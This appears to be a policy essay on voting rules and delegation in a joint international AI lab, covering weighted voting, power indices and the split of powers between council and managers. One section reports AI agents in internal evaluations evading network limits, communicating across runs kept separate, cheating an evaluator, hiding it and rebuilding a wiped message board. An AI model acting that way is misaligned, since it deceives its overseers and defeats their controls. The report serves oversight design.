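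Stephen Zamora's *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (1980) compares economic organisations and finds that the most efficient ones tended to have weighted voting, which he considered less democratic, yet also reached the most decisions by consensus. He explains this mainly by their narrow functions, objective criteria for decisions and highly competent staff, rather than by their voting rules. The comparison is old and rests on judgement, with no statistical test that could separate the effect of weighted voting from that of narrow functions. A lab could use fairly objective criteria to decide whether to buy more chips, but it would have few such criteria for deciding how a model should treat a member's enemies.

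Large states seem to accept equal votes when little depends on them. Western powers joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar tariff treaty, although each country had one vote, but it was mostly a forum for negotiation and was easy to leave. They also accepted equal votes in the UN General Assembly, but made sure that its resolutions would not be binding. The United States has never joined the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining and does not use weighted voting. This is weaker evidence, because the Senate still has not approved the treaty that created the authority, even though a 1994 revision effectively reserved the US a seat on its council.

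Small and middle-sized states do join bodies where they have few votes. The UK has about 3% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded, and the Netherlands has about 1%. Both pay correspondingly little, and a lender's decisions rarely affect their security. Weighted voting causes more resentment among states that are subject to a body's decisions but have few votes in it. Developing countries have long complained that they have too few votes in the International Monetary Fund and that its loan conditions are too strict as a result. These are the views of governments, and their citizens may think differently.

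There is little evidence on compliance beyond the rules themselves. CERN and EuroHPC both suspend the votes of members that fail to pay. This would be a weak penalty for a member that provided most of a lab's compute, because that member could respond by switching off its chips.

### When one member supplies most of the compute

Suppose state A supplies 70% of the compute for a five-member lab, and B, C, D and E supply 10%, 8%, 7% and 5%. If each state has one vote and decisions are made by simple majority, any three of the smaller members could decide how to use A's chips, despite supplying at most 25% of the total. A would probably refuse these terms if it could train a competitive model on its own, since it would be giving up control over all its chips for about 43% more compute.

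A might accept equal votes if it could not build the lab alone. Forethought notes that the US depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites, because it relies on TSMC and ASML for chips. A might also accept if the council decided only a few matters, or if a cap like CERN's limited how much A had to provide. A cynical government could accept equality because the chips were on its own territory and it could ignore any vote it disliked. The other members should worry about this, since their equal votes would then influence only decisions that A was willing to carry out.

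If votes followed compute, A would win every vote, whether the threshold was a simple majority or two-thirds. The other four could attend meetings and use the lab's models, but they could not change its decisions. They would have reason to refuse to join if they could buy similar access from a company, or if membership meant abandoning their own AI projects. They might accept if they had no good alternative and the founding treaty guaranteed them access to the models, which was roughly Europe's position in 1964. A time limit on A's majority would make them more likely to join.

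Capping votes would help more. If the treaty limited A to 40% of the votes and divided the rest in proportion, B would have 20%, C 16%, D 14% and E 10%. That is almost the same split as in the imaginary lab with 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 votes, so A could no longer pass a motion alone. A's share of the costs would then be much larger than its share of the votes, as Euratom's is at ITER, and A would probably want some guarantee about how its chips were used.

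If votes followed population, a state with cheap electricity, many data centres and five million inhabitants could supply most of the lab's compute and have the fewest votes in the council.

Votes that follow compute also need a rule for valuing it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that ITER's members contribute little money and mostly supply components, systems and buildings. The founders agreed on the value of these contributions in advance, which works for a magnet with a fixed design. But chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and a member could add a data centre shortly before an important vote. EuroHPC counts contributions in kind towards votes on a machine only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them beforehand. A lab could do the same and fix voting weights for the length of each training run, so that members could not gain votes by adding compute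 partway through.

### Double majorities and speed

A double majority protects both the largest contributor and the smaller members. Suppose a lab has five member states, and state A holds 70% of the compute-weighted votes. If a motion needs 51% of those votes and the support of three states, A must find two partners, and the others can pass nothing without A. Raising the weighted quota to two thirds without counting states would not protect the smaller members, because A could still pass motions alone.

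The protection lets the smaller members block A but not compel it to act. If training needed a vote, three of them could stop A from using the joint lab to train a model they considered dangerous. Even all four together could not make A train a medical model that it did not want to pay for.

Each extra condition also makes decisions harder to pass, because fewer combinations of members can approve them. Five members can divide into supporters and opponents in 32 ways. With weighted votes alone, a motion passes in the 16 cases where A supports it. Requiring three of the five states, without weights, also allows 16. Requiring both leaves 11, and requiring four states as well as 51% of the votes leaves five. These counts do not predict how often the council would fail to agree, because governments do not vote at random.

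The delay comes from bargaining over the last votes needed. Each additional government may need instructions from its capital, and a government that knows its vote is essential can ask for something in return. The councils of ITER and EuroHPC normally meet only twice a year, though both can hold extra sessions. EuroHPC counts absent members when calculating most of its majorities, so a government can also delay a decision by not attending.

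Intelsat's rule reduced this problem by lowering the requirement after 60 days. The rule gave the US a reason to negotiate at first and stopped Europe from blocking a launch indefinitely, but it also let the US wait out the 60 days if its other allies were on its side. A two-month delay mattered little for satellites, which took years to plan, but an AI training run might last only two months, in which case the council would be voting on a model that already existed.

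## How much influence does a given share of votes buy?

Whichever principle the members choose for dividing votes, a state's share can be a poor guide to its influence. In the imaginary five-member lab with a quota of 51, a state with 20 votes had no more influence than one with 15, and the mismatch can be larger. Suppose states A, B and C hold 48, 37 and 15 of a council's 100 votes, and a motion needs 51. A has more than three times as many votes as C, but any two states can pass a motion and none can pass one alone, so all three have the same influence. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017) opens with this example.

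At a quota of 60, A gains a veto, because B and C have only 52 votes between them. At 67, a proposal passes only if both A and B support it, and they don't need C, so C's 15 votes never make a difference.

The two best-known voting power indices, Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik, both measure how often each member is decisive across all the ways a vote could turn out. They count these cases differently, so they can give quite different results for a joint lab.

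### Counting swings

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, proposed the first of these measures in 1946, when the United Nations was new and some people hoped it would become a world government. Few people noticed his work, and the measure is usually named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who arrived at much the same one in 1965. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace this history and blame the neglect of Penrose's work for decades of confusion about what the indices measure.

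A coalition here is any set of members that votes yes. With n members there are 2^n possible coalitions, including the empty one. A member has a swing in a coalition if the motion passes with its vote and fails without it.

Banzhaf index of a member = its number of swings ÷ 2^(n − 1)

The divisor is the number of ways the other members can vote. If every member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, the index is the probability that this member's vote decides the outcome.

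In the three-state council with a quota of 60, three of the eight coalitions win: A and B with 85 votes, A and C with 63, and all three states with 100. A has a swing in each of them. B has a swing only in the coalition of A and B, because A and C can win without it. Likewise, C has a swing only in the coalition of A and C. Dividing each state's number of swings by four gives 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. Many writers then rescale these numbers to add up to 1, which gives each member's Banzhaf share. A's share is 3/5.

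Shares of voting power are misleading for comparing two voting rules. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of three states that must all agree, while a fourth has no vote. If the fourth receives a vote and a motion still needs three, each original member's index rises from 1/4 to 3/8, because it no longer depends on both of its old partners. Its share falls from 1/3 to 1/4 even though its influence has grown, because the newcomer now has some influence too.

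### Counting orders of support

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) derives an index of voting power from game theory. In the model, members join a coalition one at a time, and the member whose votes first bring the total up to the quota is pivotal. A member's index is the share of all possible orderings in which that member is pivotal.

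Three states can line up in six orders. With a quota of 60, B is pivotal in the order A, B, C, and C is pivotal in the order A, C, B. A is pivotal in the other four, because B and C cannot reach 60 without A. The index is 4/6 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, so A gets slightly more than its Banzhaf share.

Larger councils have too many orderings to list, but a formula gives the same result. For every losing coalition that the member would turn into a winning one, take the number of members already in it, s, and add up:

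s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!

The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, down to 1, so 4! is 24. This weight is largest for very small or very large coalitions, whereas the Banzhaf index gives every coalition the same weight.

The two methods also imply different ideas of power. Felsenthal and Machover associate the Banzhaf index with influence over whether a proposal passes, and the Shapley-Shubik index with a share in a prize that the winners divide. The Banzhaf index suits a vote on releasing a model's weights, since the release has the same effect whoever voted for it. But governments often negotiate a proposal's contents before voting, and Napel points out that the last supporter needed is in a good position to ask for concessions. If members were bargaining over the wording of a model specification, the Shapley-Shubik index might describe their power better.

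### Power to act and power to prevent

The sociologist James Coleman objected to the Shapley-Shubik index because most votes decide whether a body acts, and leave the winners no prize to divide. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, a paper better known in its 1971 version, measured how easily the whole body can act separately from each member's ability to block. If W is the number of winning coalitions, his three measures are:

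- the council's power to act = W ÷ 2^n
- a member's power to prevent action = its swings ÷ W
- a member's power to initiate action = its swings ÷ (2^n − W)

With a quota of 60, three of the eight possible coalitions win, so the three-state council's power to act is 3/8. A's power to prevent is 1, since no coalition wins without it. Its power to initiate is only 3/5, because by joining it could turn three of the five losing coalitions into winning ones.

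| Quota | What a motion needs | Banzhaf index of A, B, C | Shapley-Shubik index of A, B, C | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Any two states | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4/8 |
| 60 | A and one other | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/8 |
| 67 | A and B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 2/8 |
| 86 | All three | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/8 |

The Shapley-Shubik index is the same in the top and bottom rows, although a state that needs everyone's agreement is much less able to get anything done. Felsenthal and Machover count this against the index.

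Coleman found that the UN Security Council's rules nearly immobilised it from the start and that adding members made this worse. Originally a resolution needed seven of eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If an abstention counts as a no, 57 of the 2,048 possible coalitions could pass one, or 2.8%. After the council grew to 15 members and the threshold rose to nine votes, 848 of 32,768 could, or 2.6%. In reality a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, so it is somewhat easier to pass one than these percentages imply. Felsenthal and Machover complain that almost every study of voting power got the abstention rule wrong until the 1990s.

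### Luxembourg and the IMF

In 1958 the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A weighted decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had no voting power, because it could change the outcome only if the other five members cast exactly 11 votes for a proposal, and they all had even numbers of votes. Yet it had many votes for its size. *Voting power* points out that West Germany had roughly 160 times its population and only four times its votes. Luxembourg's ministers might not have noticed their lack of influence, because a member with no influence that votes at random is still on the winning side half the time.

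Luxembourg would have gained influence if a seventh state had joined with one vote while the quota stayed at 12. Its share of the votes would have fallen from 1/17 to 1/18, but its vote would have been decisive whenever the newcomer and exactly ten of the other votes were in favour. That happens in six of the 64 ways the other states could vote, so its Banzhaf index would have risen from zero to 9.4%. Even with a quota of 13, it would have risen to 6.3%. Researchers call this the paradox of new members. A joint lab that plans to sell votes in stages would have to expect that each sale could unexpectedly raise or lower existing members' influence.

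The International Monetary Fund shows how a high quota can favour one large member. Amending its rules or changing its members' capital shares takes 85% of the votes, so any state with more than 15% has a veto. Only the United States does. Its share was about 18% in 2002 (Leech, *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*) and has remained above 15% since. In Coleman's terms, its power to prevent these decisions is 1. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices*, adds that a member with a veto is still not a dictator. The same quota also makes it hard for the US to pass a reform. If the fund lowered the quota to 80%, the US would lose its veto even if no member's votes changed.

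Such oddities matter less in large bodies. Penrose argued that, with a quota of half the votes, the ratio between two members' power approaches the ratio between their votes as the number of members grows. In *LS Penrose's limit theorem* (2004), Lindner and Machover proved this for some special cases and expect it to hold more widely. A lab with five or nine members is far too small to rely on this result.

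### The square-root rule

Penrose also asked how many votes each country should have in a world assembly for every citizen to have equal influence through their government. He assumed that each government would vote as the majority of its people wished.

A citizen's influence then depends on how likely their vote is to decide the national majority and how likely their country is to decide the assembly's vote. In a country of n voters, one vote decides the majority only if all the others split evenly. If people vote independently and are equally likely to go either way, the probability of this is roughly the square root of 2/(πn). A citizen of a country with four times as many people therefore has half the chance of deciding the majority, so that country needs twice the voting power in the assembly to give its citizens equal influence. In general, each country's Banzhaf index should be proportional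 to the square root of its population.

MacAskill proposes nine founding members for a joint lab. The US has about 45% of their combined population but would have about 26% of the influence under Penrose's rule. New Zealand would have about 3% of the influence with less than 1% of the population. The drafters would still have to find votes and a quota that produce these shares of influence.

The square-root rule depends heavily on people making up their minds independently. Napel describes a different model, in which citizens of the same country tend to share opinions and delegates settle on a point along a scale. In that model, equal influence requires each country's power, measured by the Shapley-Shubik index, to be directly proportional to its population. Opinion on whether an AI model should help with military planning might well differ more between countries than within them. In that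 case, the square-root rule would give the large countries too little power.

### The US and its eight partners

In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the US has 52% of the votes and most decisions need only a simple majority. For those decisions, its Banzhaf index is 1 and everyone else's is 0.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and, in the main text of the plan, the agreement of six of the nine founders. The difficulty of reaching two thirds depends on which shares the council counts.

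| Who can vote | US votes as a share of votes that count | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and countries that bought the whole 23% | 52/100 = 52% | No, it needs 14.7 more |
| Founders and countries in good standing, after companies bought the whole 23% | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |

The US's 52 votes are exactly two thirds of 78, so it would need a partner to reach two thirds if the total rose above 78. That would happen if countries bought more than one of the 23 percentage points on sale. If companies bought nearly all of them, the US could reach two thirds alone.

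When the US reaches two thirds of the votes alone, the founders' agreement is the only remaining check. The nine founders can form 512 coalitions. The eight founders other than the US hold 15 of the founders' 67 votes, so every winning coalition must include the US. It must also include at least five of the eight. There are 56 ways to choose five of them, 28 to choose six, 8 to choose seven and one to choose all eight. That makes 93 winning coalitions out of 512, a power to act of 18%.

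The US has a swing in all 93 winning coalitions. Each of the other eight founders has a swing only when the US and exactly four of the remaining seven founders are in favour, which can happen in 35 ways. The total is 93 + 8 × 35 = 373 swings, of which the US has 24.9% and each other founder 9.4%. Before rescaling, the indices are 93/256, or 36.3%, for the US and 35/256, or 13.7%, for each other founder.

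The Shapley-Shubik index is each founder's probability of being pivotal when all nine are lined up in random order. The US is pivotal if at least five others come before it, that is, if it stands sixth, seventh, eighth or ninth. The probability is 4/9, or 44.4%. The other eight share the remaining 5/9 equally, at 6.9% each.

| | Share of founders' votes | Banzhaf share | Shapley-Shubik index | Power to prevent |
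|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 77.6% | 24.9% | 44.4% | 100% |
| Each other founder | 2.8% on average | 9.4% | 6.9% | 37.6% |

The indices disagree because they weight large coalitions differently. If all eight other founders support a motion, only the US can still stop it. The Banzhaf index counts this case as one of the US's 93 swings, while the Shapley-Shubik index gives it a weight of 1/9, as much as all 56 cases with five supporters together. In those 56 cases each of the five supporters also has a swing, so the Banzhaf index, which weights these cases more heavily, gives the smaller founders more credit.

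The choice between the results could rest on whether governments would decide independently. Napel notes that the Shapley-Shubik index also follows from assuming that all members are equally likely to support a given proposal, with a probability that varies at random between proposals. Some proposals would then be popular with nearly everyone and others with hardly anyone. Nine allies reading the same safety tests might well vote this way, and a veto would then give the United States more influence than the Banzhaf index gives it. On either measure, New Zealand has as much influence as Japan, however the eight divide their 15%.

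### What the founders' condition is worth

The indices can also show the effect of omitting the requirement for six founders, as the plan's draft treaty does. Suppose the eight smaller founders divide their 15% equally, countries buy the whole 23% and vote as one bloc, and the countries in good standing vote their 10% as another. These blocs are unrealistic, but they shorten the calculation. The figures below are Banzhaf indices before rescaling, so they are comparable across the two rules.

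| | Votes | Two thirds of votes only | Two thirds of votes and six founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 52 | 71.5% | 27.3% |
| Each other founder | 1.9 | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| Countries that bought shares | 23 | 28.5% | 9.0% |
| Countries in good standing | 10 | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Council's power to act | | 35.7% | 13.7% |

The founders' condition makes each small founder about five times as likely to be decisive. It also gives a bloc with 23 votes no more influence than one with 10, and less than a single founder with 1.9. The US and five founders have about 61 votes and need roughly five more, which either bloc can supply. A government that bought shares later would mostly be paying for a claim on the profits.

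### What the numbers leave out

These calculations leave out what governments want and which of them are allies. If the five founders from the Five Eyes alliance always voted together, they would need only one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany to reach six. The Banzhaf index of each of these four would fall from 13.7% to 6.3% with no change in the voting rules, and they could block a motion only if all four refused to support it.

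Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, replied to this kind of objection that he was measuring the inequality built into a system's rules, not how members choose to use their votes. New York's highest court accepted the argument in a case about county boards and required the boards to support their weighted voting plans with computer analyses. Felsenthal and Machover report that the US Supreme Court later rejected weighted voting, and American interest in measuring voting power declined. Leech similarly replies that giving yes and no equal probability reflects each member's right to vote either way, and is not a prediction that it will vote at random.

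The defence is convincing for a permanent institution whose members' interests will change unpredictably. It is weaker for a lab founded by nine allies who know one another's positions and may work together for only a few years. Their negotiators could reasonably start with the equal-probability count and then repeat it with the alliances they expect, as with the Five Eyes.

Bargaining is harder to include in a power index. MacAskill suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before approaching the US. If the eight agreed to vote as any five of them decided, no outcome under the main text would change, since a motion already needs the support of five of them. The coalition would gain by bargaining over the terms of the treaty, and later by offering or withholding chips and money, neither of which a power index measures.

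Some evidence suggests that the Banzhaf index reflects real influence better than the Shapley-Shubik index. Leech compared the two using a large sample of British companies, where case studies and market experience suggest when a big shareholder is effectively in control, and only the Banzhaf index fitted that evidence. But companies have thousands of small shareholders, which makes a large stake more powerful than it would be among nine governments. Leech also notes that many fund managers avoid voting and put pressure on management in private, and a government with half of the lab's chips on its territory could also press the lab's management privately.

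The indices are most useful for checking draft clauses before anyone signs. They would reveal a member in Luxembourg's position, and they show that the effect of a two-thirds rule depends on which votes count toward the total. If MacAskill's rule counted all 100 percentage points, including those that companies hold and cannot vote, the US could no longer reach two thirds alone. But if companies bought the whole 23% and the founders' condition also applied, the council's power to act would fall from 18.2% to 9.2%, again treating the countries in good standing as one bloc. The countries in good standing, which would have received their shares without paying, could then block any major decision that even one founder opposed.

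## Which decisions belong to the member states and which to the managers?

A voting power index measures influence over the motions that reach the council. Most of a lab's decisions will never reach it, because engineers adjust a training run every day and member states meet only a few times a year. The CERN council typically meets four times a year, so a two-month run could begin and end between meetings. The members therefore have to leave most decisions to the managers and work out which ones they must keep.

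### Principals and agents

Economists and political scientists study this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal authorises an agent who knows more, and may want something different, to act on its behalf. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney, applies this idea to international bodies, with the member states as principals and the people who run the organisation as agents. States delegate on conditions and can take the authority back, but in the meantime the managers may make too little effort or pursue their own aims. States can write narrow rules, choose managers carefully, demand reports or set up a second body to check on the first. These measures take time and money, so states usually tolerate some departure from what they want.

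Member states also have to agree among themselves before they can correct a manager. In the imaginary five-member lab, A holds 40 of the 100 votes and can block any decision with a quota of 67, so a director who has A's support can ignore the other four members. A director without A's support is also fairly safe as long as A and the others want different changes. A high quota therefore strengthens the managers, unless the treaty requires them to get the members' approval before they act.

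*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of delegation around AI companies, in which the public needs governments to act for it, governments need the labs, a company's board needs its executives, and users need the developers. At each link, the decision-maker may be better informed than the people who have to live with the decision, and may gain more by going ahead than by waiting. A joint lab could add links. Forethought's plan hands development to a contractor, and Petropoulos and colleagues would give programme directors extensive freedom under the Executive Director. An independent supervisor helps only partly, because it relies on the lab for access and expertise, and outsiders can't easily judge its work.

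### How CERN draws the line

The CERN convention gives the council control of policy, programmes, the budget and staffing levels. Approving a new accelerator programme takes the votes of two thirds of all member states. The council must define the programme when it approves it, including the financial and administrative arrangements, and any change to that definition needs the same majority. The director-general is the laboratory's chief executive and legal representative. The council can delegate further powers to the director-general, also by a vote of two thirds of all member states.

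Roughly speaking, CERN's member states decide whether to build a machine and its managers decide how to use it. The council used to be responsible for more of the detail. In the British foreign ministry's copy (FCDO 1960), the original convention had the council approve "detailed schemes of research", while the amended version refers to programmes of activities. The Research Board, which CERN's 2026 calendar lists under the director-general, now decides which new experiments to accept and when the accelerators run.

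If an AI lab copied CERN's division of decisions, its council would approve a data centre and its managers would choose what to train in it. CERN's members have little to fear from an experiment they dislike, but most of the danger from an AI lab would come from how the managers used the data centre.

The director-general also influences what the council votes on. In *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*, Favre (2017) writes that the director-general prepares proposals in all areas and then carries out the council's decisions. CERN's current rules of procedure, adopted in June 2023 (CERN, 2023), make the director-general the council's secretary and require the president to consult the director-general on the agenda. A state that wants to put its own paper before the council must write to both officials at least a month ahead. Amendments normally need two days' notice and a second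 state's support. At an AI lab with similar rules, a director who preferred one design for a training run could easily submit a proposal that contained only that design.

States have some defences. The president gives up their seat as a national delegate. Any five members can call an extraordinary session with ten days' notice, which the president may waive in cases of extreme urgency.

The Finance Committee is between the council and the managers. It represents every member state and approves large contracts on the council's behalf. Under its terms of reference (CERN, 2022), a budget recommendation needs the support of two thirds of the states voting, and those in favour must provide 70% of the contributions of the states present and 51% of all contributions. But if the committee twice fails to recommend a proposal, the council may vote on it with one vote for each state, so the largest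 contributors can delay a budget more easily than they can defeat it.

### Lists, limits and plans

A treaty can list the decisions reserved for the council, but anything the drafters forget then falls under the ordinary rule, as starting or pausing a run does in MacAskill's plan. Private investors face the same problem, and their shareholders' agreements typically name "reserved matters", such as issuing shares, selling major assets or borrowing above a limit, which need the consent of a set share of the owners or of a particular investor. To catch decisions that nobody thought to list, the agreements often require consent for anything outside the ordinary course of business, though lawyers could argue for a long time about what is ordinary in frontier AI. Many agreements also require consent for deals between the company and one of its shareholders. CERN's table of special majorities has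 no entry for deals with members, and a joint lab would need one if it bought chips or electricity from a member's national company.

States can combine this kind of agreement with a council. European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany, is a company whose Council acts as its shareholders' assembly.

Spending limits can divide decisions between member states and managers by size. In June 2024 CERN doubled the value above which a competitive contract needs the Finance Committee's approval, from 750,000 to 1.5 million Swiss francs. Hartley explains in *Streamlined procurement now helps us all* that the old limits dated from 1965 and Swiss prices had since risen fivefold, so even quite small purchases needed complex tenders. The limit for contracts without competition stayed at 200,000 francs, presumably because such contracts are easier to abuse.

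Inflation gradually brought more of CERN's contracts before the committee, but a limit on compute would go out of date in the opposite direction. Better algorithms let engineers train a more capable model with the same compute, so more and more important runs would fall below the limit and not go before the council. Forethought's draft treaty allows the project to change its threshold of 10^27 FLOP for this reason. Changing the threshold is not on the list of major decisions, so the US could apparently do it alone. Managers could also split a run into two smaller ones to stay below the threshold, unless the limit counted all the compute that went into a model.

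Limits based on measured capability are closer to what members care about, but someone has to measure it. The same draft suggests an expert committee, if necessary, to decide when the project has built AGI. If the managers both choose and run the tests, they control the limit.

Approving a plan in advance saves time. In 2019, CERN's council approved the strategy in the director-general's plan for the next five years, despite concerns about limited funding for new projects (CERN, 2019), and did not have to return to the strategy for every purchase. Without such a plan, a lab could face long delays. A CERN purchasing guide allows up to 12 weeks for Finance Committee approval, which is longer than a two-month training run. However, a plan depends on accurate forecasts, and an AI model can turn out to have abilities that nobody predicted.

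### Silence and emergencies

Under a silence procedure, the managers or the chair circulate a proposal, and it passes unless a member objects by a deadline. The UN General Assembly made decisions this way in 2020, when the pandemic prevented it from meeting, and gave its members at least 72 hours to object.

Under a silence procedure, a state that does not respond in effect votes yes, whereas when CERN requires two thirds of all members, a state that does not turn up in effect votes no. The silence procedure therefore favours the managers, as well as large governments with enough staff to read every proposal. For this reason, the period for objecting should start only when members have the test results, not when they receive a summary.

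The effect of an objection matters more than the deadline for raising it. If a single objection blocks a proposal, every member has a veto, but if it only forces a vote, the usual quota applies and the objector gains a few days and a debate. The treaty must also specify what happens to the run until the objection is resolved.

Emergency powers let managers act first and answer to the council afterwards, as with the Director-General's 30-day changes in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI companies, with a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, a fast appeal, and a public record of every override. Later review is of little use if the managers have already done something permanent, so emergency powers make most sense for steps the council can reverse.

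### A division for a joint lab

A joint lab could divide its decisions about models as follows. The time limits are illustrative.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a run | Director, in a yearly plan | Council approves the plan; director starts runs within it | Same day within the plan; ten days for a vote outside it |
| Continue a run | Head of training | Director if results match the forecast; otherwise council, by silence | Hours, or 72 hours |
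| Pause | Any engineer | Senior manager on duty; director reviews | Minutes; review within a day |
| Use a model internally | Head of the team that wants it | Director for supervised use; council for unsupervised work with wide access | A day, or one week by silence |
| Deploy to outsiders | Director, with test results | Council vote; silence for minor updates | Two weeks, or one week |
| Release weights | Director or any member | Council vote only | At least 30 days |
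| Change the model specification | Director or any member | Council for principles; director for details | 30 days, or immediately with notice |

The members can decide how to use the compute by approving a yearly plan, so that chips don't sit idle while the members vote on each run. The plan should give each run's purpose, its maximum compute and the test results that the managers expect at each checkpoint. A run outside the plan would need its own vote, with the same notice that CERN gives for an extraordinary session.

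The managers may continue a run as long as the model's results match those expected, because the members approved the run on that basis. If the model does much better than expected at, say, breaking into computers, the run should pause at its checkpoint for 72 hours while the members consider the result. The pause would add about 5% to a two-month run, or more if a member objects and forces a vote.

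Pausing a run has to be quick, and it mainly wastes chip time. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production and nobody may punish them for it. Engineers in a joint lab would need similar protection, especially if their home government wanted the run to finish. The senior manager on duty should hold the power to pause, because the director may be asleep or in a meeting with ministers. This power would be in addition to any veto the safety authority has.

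The council should decide whether to deploy a model because deployment exposes people in every member state, and possibly elsewhere, to it. The two-week period matches how long CERN's delegates normally have documents before a session. Developers update models often, so a full vote on each update would overload the council. An update could pass without a vote if no member objected, the agreed tests showed no new dangerous abilities, and the model gained no new tools.

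Each member government should have to vote on a release of model weights, rather than consent by silence, because a release is permanent and seldom urgent. Any member should be able to propose a release, since the managers might prefer to keep the model to themselves.

The model specification is harder to divide. The council could set the principles, such as whose orders the model follows and what it must never help with, and leave the examples and wording to the managers, who have to fix faults quickly. But these details can settle questions of principle. If managers added an example in which the model helped a member's intelligence service break into a foreign network, they would in effect be making foreign policy. Any member should therefore have, say, two weeks to refer a change by the managers to the council.

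### Work before any deployment vote

The break-in at Hugging Face was part of a longer episode inside OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, agents in its internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this account from a UN scientific panel. After OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. A vote on deployment would not have prevented any of this, because it all happened before such a vote would have been due.

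In this case the managers lacked the information too, whereas in the usual principal-agent problem they know something the principal does not. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, so an honest director would have had little to report to a council meeting in June. Members would need to require reports of unexplained behaviour as well as known dangers, and accept that most of these reports would turn out to be trivial.

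The council could not practically approve all internal use, because engineers must run a model to test it. Dividing approvals by what a model can reach would be more workable. The director could approve a model that suggests code for a person to review. The council would have to approve agents that worked unsupervised on the lab's training code, could start jobs on its chips or had open access to the internet. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that would help enforce this boundary. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system would log what the agent did.

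Forethought's draft treaty requires members that train large models outside the project to accept checks to confirm that those models cannot meaningfully automate AI research. It contains no equivalent rule for the project's own models.

The main objection to requiring governments to approve unsupervised research by a model is the delay. Such research is where a model could help the lab most, and a competitor would not wait a week for governments to agree. Governments could avoid most of the delay by approving a whole class of tasks at once and renewing the approval every few months. The managers would still decide which tasks belonged to the class, though, and could split a large project into small tasks that each looked harmless. Rosenbacke and colleagues' register would make that easier to spot but would not prevent it.

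### Recording who can say no

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, is mainly about companies and defines control more strictly than most governance documents do. Someone identifiable must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action in time, and must answer for failing to do so. The paper asks developers to publish who inside the organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI systems build new ones faster than people can check them. An adequate answer includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and either a stop that the organisation has used or tested or an admission that it has done neither.

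They also propose that the organisation complete a written record of each important decision before acting on it. The record would list who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. The organisation would add the outcome later. Records would cover releases and early choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. The public would see a summary, while the names of objectors would stay with an independent supervisor. A "governance map" would show who holds each power, who can override them and where they must report an override.

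Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person, not a committee, to own each decision. That would suit the managers of a joint lab better than its council, which is a committee of governments. For the council, the nearest equivalent is a record of how each state voted. CERN keeps one for open votes, but it always uses secret ballots for appointments and admissions, and for anything else if two member states ask. If a joint lab adopted that rule, two governments could hide who had approved a dangerous deployment.

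The case for these measures rests mostly on analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty older mechanisms, from juries to bank supervision, and acknowledge that all of them dealt with something slower than frontier AI. They say governance theory explains the form of their proposals but does not prove the proposals would work. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The first proposed step, publishing a map or a record, would not stop a run by itself.

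Their most useful suggestion for a council may be to publish how long each model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. A joint lab would also need to publish how long its members took to decide. If checking takes three weeks and governments need two more to consider the results, a lab that finishes a model every two months will either spend more than half of each cycle waiting or start the next model before its members have judged the last one.

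## Should it take fewer votes to pause training than to deploy a model?

If the managers can pause a run within minutes, the council's power to pause matters mainly when the managers want to continue and some governments do not. A needless pause mainly wastes chip time, while wrongly continuing or deploying may do permanent harm, so the members have a reason to let a few members pause training but require many votes to deploy a model.

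### How one quota affects another

CERN uses different voting quotas for different decisions, but those decisions are mostly separate. In an AI lab, the same model goes through a series of votes, so the quota for one step can undermine the quota for another.

Suppose nine members have one vote each. If deployment takes seven votes, any three members can block it by withholding their votes. If everyone votes, letting three members stop a training run at a checkpoint has the same effect as requiring seven votes to continue it. A member's absence makes the run more likely to continue if stopping it takes three votes, and more likely to stop if continuing it takes seven.

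If deployment took five votes and a pause took six, five members could deploy a model and the other four could not withdraw it, even if one of the five changed its mind. But if three members could pause any model in use, those who lost a deployment vote could withdraw the model the next day, so deployment would in practice need seven votes instead of five. The treaty could prevent this by requiring any pause to be based on evidence that the council did not have when it approved the model.

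### Nine members and one warning

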